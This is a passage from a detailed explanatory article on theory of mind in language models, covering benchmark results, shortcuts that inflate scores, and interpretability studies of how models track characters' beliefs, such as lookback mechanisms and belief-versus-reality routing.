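GPT-5 made essentially no errors on a moved-object task reported in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026). The task measures the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate the chance that others will look for an object where they themselves know it to be. GPT-5 put the chance that the character would look in the container matching the character's belief at about 100%, and in the one that held the object at 0%, whether or not the story revealed the new location. GPT-4o, an older model, gave the correct container 43% when the story did not reveal the new location and about 77% when it did, the reverse of the human bias.

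Models still do worse than humans on harder tests. FANToM is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) built on conversations in which some participants miss part of what the others say. It includes several kinds of question about the same missed information, and a model gets credit under the strictest score only if it answers all of them correctly. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, compares recent results with those from 2023.

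| | Strict FANToM score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4, the best model in 2023 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.4 |
| People | 87.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60. The models did worse at listing everyone who could answer a question than at picking out one person's belief. People scored almost the same on each kind of question. Developers have released stronger models since, so the remaining gap may now be smaller.

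### From a belief to an action

All these tests end with a question about what a character believes or will do. In ordinary life we also use the answer, for instance to decide what to tell someone. Models that correctly identify what someone believes don't always use that answer in the next step.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) distinguishes explicit theory of mind, which is recognising a mental state, from applied theory of mind, which is using that state to predict or judge behaviour. The paper measures the gap as accuracy on explicit questions minus accuracy on applied ones, testing Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-oss 20B on four benchmarks.

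The largest gaps appeared on SimpleToM, which has three questions for every story. Suppose Priya takes a sealed pot of yoghurt to the till, and the yoghurt has gone off. Does Priya know that it has gone off? Will she pay for it or complain? If she pays, was that reasonable? Llama scored 99.4% on the first type of question, 28.9% on the second and 26.2% on the third. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Llama's average of 51.5% is close to that, but its 28.9% on the second type means it favoured the wrong answer. It may have been predicting what someone who knew the facts would do, even though it correctly reported that the character didn't know them.

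Part of this failure is easy to fix. With a reminder of the character's mental state in the prompt, Llama's accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 63.2%. It reached 69.7% when Saxena and colleagues also trained the model briefly on answered questions from similar stories, undoing the training before the next test. Putting answered examples in the prompt instead of training on them raised the accuracy of behaviour predictions to 66.0% but lowered the accuracy of Llama's judgements to 14.0%. The gap varied a lot between benchmarks. On OpenToM it was at most 8.5 points, and on DynToM, which follows mental states as they change, Qwen did better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones.

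Saxena and colleagues asked whether the models lack the reasoning needed to apply a belief or have it but fail to use it. The models' recovery after a reminder or an answered example favours the second explanation for some of the errors. But the researchers concede that this doesn't prove the models already had the knowledge, because the reminder or example also supplies information.

There is one more step, from predicting what someone will do to responding sensibly. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, use "literal" theory of mind for the ability to predict others' behaviour and "functional" theory of mind for the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. (Predicting behaviour therefore counts as applied in Saxena and colleagues' terms but as literal in these.) They measure the functional kind by regret, the reward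 that a player loses by not making the best response:

regret = Σ (r* − r)

The sum runs over the rounds of a game, r* is the reward from the best response to the other player, and r is the reward received.

Their simplest test was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Playing at random earns 0 per round on average, 1 less than always winning, so its regret is 1 per round. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97 per round, barely better than random play. If it had played the move that beat its own prediction, its regret would have been about 0.05. Llama 3 70B did better, but even when the researchers told it the opponent's next move, its regret was 0.24. A simple program that wasn't told the next move, but learned from the results of earlier rounds,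 had a regret of 0.08.

The pattern reversed in a model trained to reason, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Its regret was only 0.07, but it predicted just 63.7% of the opponent's moves, so it was playing better than its stated predictions would have allowed. Its regret went back up to 0.91 against a less predictable opponent that responded to the model's moves.

Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither ability implies the other, and I think the results support this. Their functional test still reveals little about mechanism, because they explicitly don't require an internal model of the other player's mind, and the program with a regret of 0.08 has no concept of belief.

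Newer models do better when they have to influence what someone believes. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) reports a test in which models had to plan and act to give someone else a particular belief. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with about 55% for people and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Writing out everyone's beliefs

Tests can also go beyond the final answer by making the model state what every character believes. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but also say that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. The second answer can't be right, because Bob doesn't know she moved it.

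*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tests for such errors using 895 short stories with 22,343 statements, each recording a fact of the story or a character's belief. The model first reads a story and lists its facts and the characters' beliefs. It then receives the reference list and labels each statement in seven ways, including whether it is true, who has access to the information and how the character came to believe it.

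The score for the first stage combines precision P, the share of the model's statements that match the reference list, and recall R, the share of the reference list that the model recovers:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an F1 of 61.6%. All the models recovered plain facts more reliably than characters' beliefs. In the second stage, the best overall accuracy was 86%, but no model exceeded 75% on the question of who has access to the information.

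Models that listed beliefs well did not necessarily answer questions well. Gemma 3 27B ranked second of nine models at listing beliefs (58.0%) but last at answering ordinary questions about the same stories (54.0%). Bawatneh and colleagues also found models that answered every question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while that character was absent.

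The exact percentages call for some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 judged the matches, although people checked a small sample of both. When the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge instead, F1 scores rose by 14 to 19 points, but the ranking changed little. A written list of beliefs is also still behaviour, so it may not show how the model reached its answer. A model might answer correctly from an internal record that it describes badly, or write an excellent list that it did not use to reach its answer.

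### Shortcuts, and how to remove them

A model can often pass a theory-of-mind test without considering anyone's beliefs. The table gives four ways this can happen.

| Shortcut | How it produces a right answer | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recency | The right answer is the place that the story mentioned last | Vary the order of mention independently of what the character knows |
| Copying | The story mentions only one possible answer | Mention two, so that guessing gives 50% |
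| Familiar template | In most such stories, whoever left the room looks in the first place | Keep the form of the story but change what the character knows |
| Training on the test | The model has seen the story and its answer | Write new stories and test the model before publishing them |

These shortcuts can produce high scores. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes two rules for ExploreToM, a benchmark of stories about objects moving between rooms and containers. The first rule is to answer any question about a room with the only room in the story, or the most prominent one. It applies to 58% of the benchmark and is right 98% of the time. The second is to answer the remaining questions with the last container mentioned, which is right 72% of the time. Someone who followed both rules would score about 87% without considering what any character saw. Two similar rules score 75% on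 ToMi, an older benchmark based on the Sally story.

Without a control for copying, a model can seem to have an ability it lacks. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) gives the example of a 3-billion-parameter model that can't follow what one character thinks another believes. The model was right 94% of the time when the story mentioned only one colour, which it could copy, but 28% of the time when the story mentioned two.

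Rewording a story helps control for memorised phrasing, and researchers have paraphrased ToMi to break accidental links between words and answers (*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, 2026). But rewording leaves a familiar template in place. Strachan and colleagues wrote new items as well as using published tests, which critics said GPT-4 had probably seen in training. The models' false-belief scores on the new items were nearly perfect, which counts against memorised wording. But these items followed the same logic as the old ones, so a model that had learned only the template would have passed them too. The true-belief stories in Kosinski's later test control for this better, because the usual answer is wrong in them.

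New test items can also end up in the training data of later models. The passages that Trott and colleagues used come from a 2023 study, and *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on the same 192 passages. Some later models may well have been trained on them. Ullman declined to publish a systematic set of alterations for this reason, and apologised in a footnote for the ones already in the paper.

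### Why the score doesn't identify the method

Beyond particular shortcuts, Ullman worries that a model with enough training data might have seen so many stories that every new variation is close to one of them. It would then pass each new test without having learned a general method, and more tests of the same kind would never reveal this. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues treat theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and similarly object that the usual benchmarks don't test for one.

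Test scores can still provide evidence about theory of mind. Researchers who study animals also have to infer an ability from behaviour that simple associations might explain. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend the approach used in animal research, which is to rule out the alternatives one at a time and build a case from converging evidence. Suppose a model answers correctly when the order of mention changes, when Sally watches the move, when the container is transparent and when the question is about Anne. Each result eliminates some rule that doesn't depend on what the characters know. If the model also predicts behaviour correctly and acts on its predictions, the simplest remaining explanation is that it uses information about who saw what.

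The controls in the table don't show how a model uses that information. A model would pass every control whether it recorded what Sally knows while reading the story or worked it out only at the question. One way to distinguish these possibilities is to look for a record of Sally's belief at the story's tokens, which come before the question, and test whether changing that record changes the answer.

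## How does a model work out what a character believes?

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) describes an early search for such a record, using stories from the BigToM benchmark. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains and ran Mistral-7B-Instruct on the text. They then trained two probes on each attention head's output at the last token, one to predict whether the statement was true and the other to predict whether Noor would think it was true.

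Many attention heads carried the first piece of information. Most heads did no better than chance on the second, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that takes video as well as text. Probes on many of that model's heads could read what a character in a simple grid world believed.

Probing can't establish whether a model uses the information it encodes, so Zhu and colleagues also tried steering. Without steering, Mistral answered 33% of the false-belief questions correctly. Steering its attention heads towards "Noor would think this true" gave 30%, no better than steering in a random direction. Steering towards "Noor would think this true, but it is false" raised the score to 66% and lowered the score on true-belief stories from 95% to 85%. Part of this change could be a bias towards whichever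 answer contradicts reality. However, the share of scenarios in which Mistral got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right rose from 31% to 58%, so steering probably did more than shift a bias. In DeepSeek-7B, the false-belief score also rose, but that share only went from 37% to 38%.

Even where steering works, it doesn't show whether the model kept a record for Noor while reading or worked out her view at the last token. More recent work often has the same limitation. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) had a model read a negotiation, copied its internal activity into a second copy of the model, and asked the second copy what the negotiators believed. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy for one negotiator's beliefs was 25% with activity from layer 2 and 9% from layer 24. They conclude that the early layers encode mental states. But activity that early is still close to the text, so the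 second copy may have worked out the beliefs on its own. *Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in the Pythia and OLMo models. As Pythia-1B trained, its ability to handle beliefs and the damage done by masking these heads changed together. This identifies components that matter but doesn't show what procedure they carry out.

### From binding to belief

The best account of the procedure grew out of research on binding, such as Feng and Steinhardt's work on the tags that link a name to its country. Prakash and colleagues also build on a 2024 study by Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui of how models remember facts such as which box contains coffee. Dai and colleagues found a few directions in the internal activity that encode an ordering ID, which marks an item as the first, second or third of its kind. Editing the activity along these directions changed which contents the model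 assigned to which box. When Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer on symbolic programs in 2025, binding emerged in three phases, starting with shallow shortcuts and ending with a systematic method.

To find out whether models track beliefs in a similar way, Prakash and colleagues (ICLR 2026) created a dataset called CausalToM. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The prompt also includes rules. For example, a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action, and the answer is "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container.

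The researchers needed new stories because interchange interventions require pairs that differ in one controlled respect, and ordinary benchmark stories stop making sense when someone changes a detail. For example, if a BigToM story has a flood that follows the opening of a gate, the flood makes no sense in a version where the gate stays closed. CausalToM combines 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents, and a researcher can change any one of them without changing the rest.

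### Two lookbacks

The mechanism that Prakash and colleagues propose works much like a cloakroom ticket. The attendant pins half of a ticket to your coat and gives you the other half, which has the same number. Later, the attendant matches your half to the one on the coat and brings you the coat. Nobody has to carry the coat in the meantime, and the number doesn't have to describe it.

In a mechanism called a lookback, the model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to the payload, which is the information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head at the later token uses the pointer as its query, finds the matching address and copies the payload to that token.

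Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers it as follows.

1. It gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first container and beer the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second of their kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the IDs of Carla and the cup together with the drink's own ID. It does the same for Bob and the bottle at "beer".
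3. When it reaches the question, it brings the IDs of Carla and the cup to the final token, the colon after "Answer".
4. It looks for the drink stored with that pair of IDs and retrieves the drink's ID, in this case "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
5. It uses "second drink" as a new pointer and retrieves the word "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

If the question is instead what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointer combines the first character with the second container. No drink is stored with that pair, so the correct answer is "unknown". The paper's pseudocode for the algorithm has no branch for this case, so it doesn't explain how a failed match leads to that answer.

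The final token receives the drink's ID and then the drink itself. A single lookup could have fetched the drink directly, so the claim that there are two lookups can be tested. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the study's main model, has 80 layers, and the steps appear in roughly this order.

| Place in the text | What the vector carries | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names and containers in the story | Their ordering IDs | 20–34 |
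| Drinks in the story | The IDs of the drink, its character and its container | 33–38 |
| Final token | The ID of the correct drink | 34–52 |
| Final token | The correct drink | From about 56, after retrieval at 52–56 |

### Why the model answers "beer"

The layers in the table come from interchange interventions. The most informative is the coffee-and-tea swap mentioned earlier. In the original story, Bob's bottle of beer comes first and Carla's cup of coffee second, and the answer to the question about Carla and the cup is "coffee". In the second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea and Bob then fills the bottle with, say, water, so the answer to the same question is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied only the vector at the final token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

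| If the copied vector carries | The model should answer |
| --- | --- |
| The drink to name | "tea" |
| The names "Carla" and "cup" | "coffee" |
| The position of the correct drink in the story | "beer" |
| Nothing that affects the answer | "coffee" |

Between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer". From layer 56 it answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

If the model had already copied its answer to the final token by layer 34, the swap would have made it output "tea". If it had carried the names forward and looked up Carla's drink at the end, it would have output "coffee", since both runs ask about Carla and the cup. The algorithm predicts "beer" because the correct drink in the second story is the first one mentioned, and beer is the first mentioned in the original.

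This result shows that the final token holds a position rather than a word or a name, but it doesn't show which position. In the second story, Carla is also the first character and the cup is the first container, so a vector that carried those two IDs, but not yet the drink's own ID, would also lead to "beer". Other tests are needed to tell these possibilities apart.

The swap also worked when it replaced only part of the vector. Prakash and colleagues searched for a small set of directions that carry the pointer and used the formula

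h_new = W·h_second + (I − W)·h_original

where h_second and h_original are the vectors from the two runs, W keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions, and I − W keeps the rest. They chose the directions by training a mask to make the predicted answer as likely as possible on 80 examples, and checked it on another 80.

### Changing one half of the ticket

Prakash and colleagues tested the binding step with a second story that had the same two sentences in the opposite order. They replaced the vector at "beer" with the vector at "beer" from the reversed story, and did the same for "coffee". Each new vector represented the same drink as the one it replaced, but carried the IDs of the other drink's position. A question about Carla and the cup still produced a pointer to the second character and second container, but those IDs were now at "beer". The model's answer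 changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably when the vectors were replaced at layers 33–38. If the vectors had held only the identity of the drink, the answer would not have changed, because each drink stayed where it was.

The researchers then changed the IDs at their source, the names and containers in the story. If the model uses this algorithm, its answer should stay the same, because both copies of each ID come from that source and would still match after the change. The answer did stay the same in most cases. But when the researchers held the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that the addresses kept their old IDs, the same change made the model name the other drink. This worked at layers 20–34.

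The result is hard to explain without some kind of matching. If the names and containers simply passed information along to the answer, an edit should take effect whether or not something else stays fixed.

Further tests in the appendices separate the character's ID from the container's. When a question pairs a character with the other character's container, the answer is "unknown". Changing the ID at the character's name in the question, from first to second or the reverse, makes the model output the drink in that container instead. The pointer therefore passes through the words of the question before it reaches the final token.

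### When one character can see the other

Some CausalToM stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe Bob's. Bob should then know what is in the cup, so the answer to the question about Bob and the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for these stories. They propose that the model creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to the later tokens as a pointer, which the model follows to retrieve information about the character Bob can see. To test this, they used pairs of stories in which one character can see the other only in the second story. They looked for layers at which swapping activations from the second run into the first would change the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink.

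| Vectors replaced | Layers at which the answer changes |
| --- | --- |
| The visibility sentences | 10–23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Neither of the first two swaps works at layers 24–31. Their explanation is that the lookback happens at these layers, and swapping only one side leaves the address and pointer mismatched. Swapping both makes them match again.

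This evidence is weaker than that for the first two lookbacks. The same gap could appear if the information moved to the question gradually over several layers, without a pointer, because a swap on one side would then replace only part of the information. And if the two stories differ only in who can see whom, replacing the visibility sentences and the question and answer tokens replaces nearly everything that differs between the runs, so the answer would change under almost any mechanism.

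The payload's content is also uncertain. When Prakash and colleagues blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, the intervention succeeded less often. They speculate that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID, which the model uses to find that character's drink. But in a story with two characters, a payload meaning "Bob can see the second character" would lead to the same answers as one meaning "Bob knows everything".

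A later paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, shows how strongly answers depend on who saw what. In its stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the answer about her belief in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B. When the text stated a belief, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", adding a clause about visibility left the answer the same in every Qwen case and 95% of Mistral cases. A stated belief apparently doesn't need a lookback to what the character saw. These experiments changed only the text, and the paper acknowledges that it does not locate the circuit that derives a belief from what someone saw. It argues that both kinds of belief end up in the same internal "value slot", and a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*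 (2026), treats the lookback as one stage of a wider mechanism.

### Other models and other stories

Each intervention used 80 cases that the model already answered correctly, so the algorithm explains how the model succeeds on one kind of story but not why it makes errors. It may not describe weaker models at all. Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models on CausalToM and chose the only three that were more than 80% accurate both with and without visibility sentences. The table shows those three and some of the others.

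| Model | Without visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 39% |

The researchers repeated the main interventions on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found the same pattern. To limit costs, they swapped only whole vectors in these models, so they didn't check whether the information again lies along a few directions.

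Another limitation of CausalToM is that its characters never have false beliefs, because nobody refills a container. Bob either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. When he does know, a question about his belief has the same answer as a question about the container's actual contents.

Prakash and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, which does include false beliefs. In one pair of stories, the answer was "almond milk" in the original and "thrilling plot" in the second. Copying the vector at the final token from the second run made the model answer "oat milk", the other kind of milk in the original story. This worked at layers 33–51, almost the same range as in CausalToM. For visibility, swapping the vectors at the sentence about what the character saw worked up to layer 17, and swapping those at the question worked after layer 26.

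They call these results preliminary because BigToM's less regular stories ruled out some of the experiments. The directions that encode the pointer differ substantially between the two datasets, though the pointer seems to have the same function in both. So the algorithm may generalise, but a tool trained to read or edit the pointer in CausalToM stories would probably fail on BigToM.

All three models could handle stories with three characters, containers and drinks when no character could see another, and the Qwen model used the same two lookbacks there. None of the models could answer consistently once the stories said who could see whom, so nobody could run the test that would best reveal what the visibility payload contains.

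### Longer lists and nested beliefs

In the lists of twenty described earlier, an item's place in the list wasn't enough for models to find the answer, and they also relied on the name in the question and a direct pointer to the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that earlier studies of short lists, including the one by Prakash and colleagues, asked only about the last item in each group. CausalToM questions, for example, always ask for the drink, which comes after the character and the container.

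Which mechanism a model needs depends on what the question asks for. Attention can't draw on later words, so in "Tim loves tea" the vector at "tea" can include Tim's name, but the vector at "Tim" can't include tea. If a question names Tim and asks for the drink, the model can find it through the name stored at "tea". If the question asks who loves tea, the model can't use that route in reverse and relies more on the direct pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by leaving the name-based mechanism out of their simulation of a small Gemma model. This barely reduced the match with the model's probabilities when the answer came first in its group, but when the answer came last, the match fell from 0.94 to 0.75.

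Their lists contain no beliefs, so this is indirect evidence about theory of mind. If belief tracking depends on the same mechanisms, a model should also use the others when a story has many characters, and two lookbacks based on ordering IDs would be an incomplete account.

Questions about nested beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, are often easier than they look. If all four people saw the cake's last move together, and knew that the others saw it, that one event determines the answer at every layer. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used stories in which a different event determines the answer at each layer. Without extended reasoning, four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on questions about one person's belief and 20.0% on questions with four layers. People, who couldn't reread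 the stories, got 6.7% of the four-layer questions right.

To find out what evidence models use to answer these questions, You and colleagues blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph of the story at a time, in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. When the model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that settled the full question cut the log-probability of the answer by 16.7 in Gemma and 12.1 in Qwen. (A drop of 12 divides a probability by more than 160,000.) Hiding a paragraph that settled only a shorter version of the question, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, cut it by 0.5 or less. Hiding those paragraphs would probably have had a larger effect if the models used a chain of lookbacks, finding what Amy knows, then what she thinks Ben knows, and so on.

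The models' wrong answers showed the same pattern, but with the wrong paragraph. On four-layer questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question, with fewer people in it. In these cases, hiding the paragraph that settled the shorter version had the largest effect 81% of the time for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, while hiding the paragraph the models should have used made almost no difference.

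You et al. then had models do only part of the task. The model read the story once and recorded each event and who knew about it, and an ordinary program used these records to look up the answer. Average accuracy on four-layer questions was 70.3%, compared with 48.3% for the best prompting method. The remaining errors seem to come mostly from mistakes in the records, since the program answered every question in a tested subset correctly when the records were correct.

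They also used patching on three-layer questions, changing one name at a time. Information about each person reached the final token directly from that person's name, with little sign that it passed through the other names. This counts against a chain that runs from name to name, although You and colleagues say it doesn't rule out nested representations elsewhere in the model.

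## How does a model keep belief apart from reality, and is the machinery specific to minds?

The characters in CausalToM never hold false beliefs, so the lookback mechanism explains how a model finds what someone knows but not how it keeps a mistaken belief separate from the facts. In July 2026, Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han studied this problem in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using texts as short as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

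The two sentences came in random order, so a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour. Base models tended to do this without examples, so their prompts began with a few worked examples, worded differently from the test. When asked about Anna, the models gave the believed colour 82–100% of the time and the real colour at most 3% of the time.

A model could keep belief apart from reality in at least two ways. It could mark "blue" as a mere belief where the word occurs, or it could store both colours in the same way and select one when it reaches the question. Distinguishing these possibilities requires changing one part of a vector and leaving the rest alone.

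### Distributed alignment search

The vector at a single token encodes many things at once, so swapping the whole vector doesn't show which part changed the answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a small set of directions in the vector that is enough to change the answer in a predicted way.

1. Choose a token, a layer and a number of directions, for example eight.
2. Run the model on a base prompt and on a source prompt that should give a different answer.
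3. Replace the part of the base vector that lies along the chosen directions with the same part of the source vector, and let the model finish.
4. Adjust the directions to make the predicted answer more probable, keeping the model's own weights fixed.
5. Repeat steps 2–4 many times, then test the directions on prompts that played no part in the search.

The swap in step 3 uses the same formula as the partial swap of the pointer in CausalToM, with W = RRᵀ. The columns of R are the learned directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others.

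*One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a companion paper by the same team, shows how much the search adds. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, the swap was meant to make the model give an object's colour in a painting instead of its real colour.

| Directions swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
| --- | --- |
| One random direction | 58% |
| One direction computed from average differences | 58% |
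| One learned direction | 88% |
| Two learned directions | 97% |
| Four learned directions | 100% |

The random direction did surprisingly well because almost any direction carries some information about the painting's colour. Only the amount by which the learned directions beat 58% counts as evidence for them. The later step of removing these directions matters because a search this flexible might also find directions that can change the answer but that the model never uses.

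### One slot for both colours

Steele, Wen and Han first searched at the colour word, where they trained a set of directions to control the answer about Anna's belief. They then tested the same set on questions about reality, and also did the reverse. If the directions trained on belief marked the colour as a belief, they should have had little effect on answers about reality. The table shows what share of its original effect each set kept on the other kind of question.

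| Model | Effect kept |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87% |

Random directions scored about 3%. The result also held at five depths in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and with stories about materials instead of colours. The researchers call these directions a value slot, because they hold the colour without specifying whose version of the facts it belongs to.

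### A router at the question

The choice between versions happens at the end of the prompt. To show this, the researchers copied a few learned directions from a second text about a different object and colour, such as "Ben believes the bowl is green", into the last token of an unfinished sentence about Anna's cup, "The cup is". Models usually complete this sentence with the real colour, red.

| If the copied part carries | The model should answer |
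| --- | --- |
| A colour | "green" |
| An instruction to use the believed colour | "blue" |
| Nothing that affects the answer | "red" |

The models always answered "blue", never "green". Likewise, copying from a text about reality into a question about Anna's belief produced "red" every time. The researchers call the directions that do this a router. As with the coffee-and-tea swap, the result is convincing because the predicted answer doesn't appear in the copied text.

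Belief and reality seem to have separate routers. When the researchers used either router in place of the other, it had at most 28% of the proper router's effect, and none in Mistral. The two routers' sets of directions are also close to perpendicular.

They then removed each router from an ordinary run, with nothing copied in.

| Model | Question about | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
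| OLMo-2-7B | Belief | 0.956 | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 1.000 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Belief | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 0.77 | 0.02 |

The models' answers shifted towards the other version rather than becoming random, so when asked about Anna's belief, they tended to give the real colour. Removing the wrong router or a random set of directions had little effect. This is stronger evidence than the swap was that the models normally use these directions, though Qwen's accuracy was low to begin with.

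One control failed in Qwen. Adding the belief router to a question the model already answers with the believed colour should change nothing, but it sometimes disrupted the answer. Steele, Wen and Han attribute this to the copied states differing slightly from those the model normally computes at that point. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models met the accuracy requirements on only one of five samples of stories, while the 14-billion-parameter model met them on all five.

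### What a probe would have suggested

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the colour word distinguished a believed colour from a real one with 100% accuracy in layers 1–28. But the interventions show that the directions controlling the colour there don't select between the believed and the real colour, so the probe result alone doesn't establish that the model separates belief from reality at that word.

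The model could still use the information. When the router selects Anna's version, the model has to find the matching colour, and whatever distinguishes the two colour words could serve as an address, as the ordering IDs do in a lookback. The router would then be part of the pointer. The researchers consider this possible but did not test the queries and keys that attention uses, which they say would be necessary to check it.

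### How a value gets into the slot

A prompt can state a belief outright, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", or the model may have to infer it from what Anna saw, as in a normal false-belief task. As described earlier, only inferred beliefs depend much on visibility, but models seem to represent both kinds in the same place. In base models, directions trained on one kind kept 74–97% of their effect on the other. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, directions trained on stated beliefs kept only 47% of their effect on inferred ones, so the overlap is not complete.

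Even full control of the slot might not give control over everything the model does with the colour. In an experiment from the companion paper, Qwen2.5-3B read an object's colour and a rule that sent blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. Directions trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed who received the object. Directions trained to change the recipient did so every time and also changed the reported colour 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where the colour directions changed the recipient 49% of the time. These stories contained no beliefs, but something similar might help explain why models that correctly report a character's belief can fail to use it when they predict behaviour.

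### The jump between 3 and 7 billion parameters

Steele, Wen and Han worked mainly with models of 7 billion parameters or more because smaller ones failed the behavioural test. In the stories about two painters, three models of about 3 billion parameters couldn't reliably identify what colour the observer thought the cup was. Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 87% of the time, but its accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on which painter came last. Three 7-billion-parameter models succeeded in either order.

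Part of this jump comes from how the researchers prompted the models. After four worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B reached 87% on the same task regardless of sentence order, so it could already work out a belief from what someone saw. But when the task required keeping a belief separate from a conflicting fact, examples that raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 95% led Qwen2.5-3B to use a strategy that depended on sentence order.

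Nested beliefs give an even clearer example. Asked what Anna thinks Ben believes, base Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 94%. But the base model scored 99% when the prompt made it first work out Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. Instruction tuning may mostly have taught the model to take these steps without being told to, rather than given it a new ability.

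Large models also need enough training data. Rivière and colleagues used the 192 stories of the David-and-Marta type to test the OLMo 2 and Pythia models throughout training. The Pythia models, which trained on about a tenth as much text or less, stayed at chance at every size. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, late in their main training. Even then, they passed the false-belief stories only when the last sentence was about what David "thinks". When it was about where he goes to look, they scored below chance, although later training improved the larger model's score.

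### Beliefs, paintings and yesterday

A cup that is red now may have been blue yesterday, and it can be blue in a painting, a dream or someone's belief. Formal semantics, the logical study of meaning, treats these cases differently because they support different inferences. For example, if Anna believes the cup is blue and the cup is her birthday present, it doesn't follow that she believes her birthday present is blue, because she may not know that the cup is her present. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead saw phrases such as "Anna believes" and "in the painting" as performing the same operation, which opens a "mental space" and places values in it.

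The companion paper asks which of these pictures fits language models. The researchers trained eight directions to control the colour in one type of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be blue", and applied them unchanged to beliefs, paintings and past events. They scored the result as

transfer index = (effect on other types − effect of random directions) ÷ (effect on own type − effect of random directions)

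An index of 1 means the directions work as well on the other types as on their own type. The researchers had decided beforehand to count an index of 0.7 as one shared mechanism.

| Model | Answers changed, own type | Answers changed, other types | Transfer index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 |
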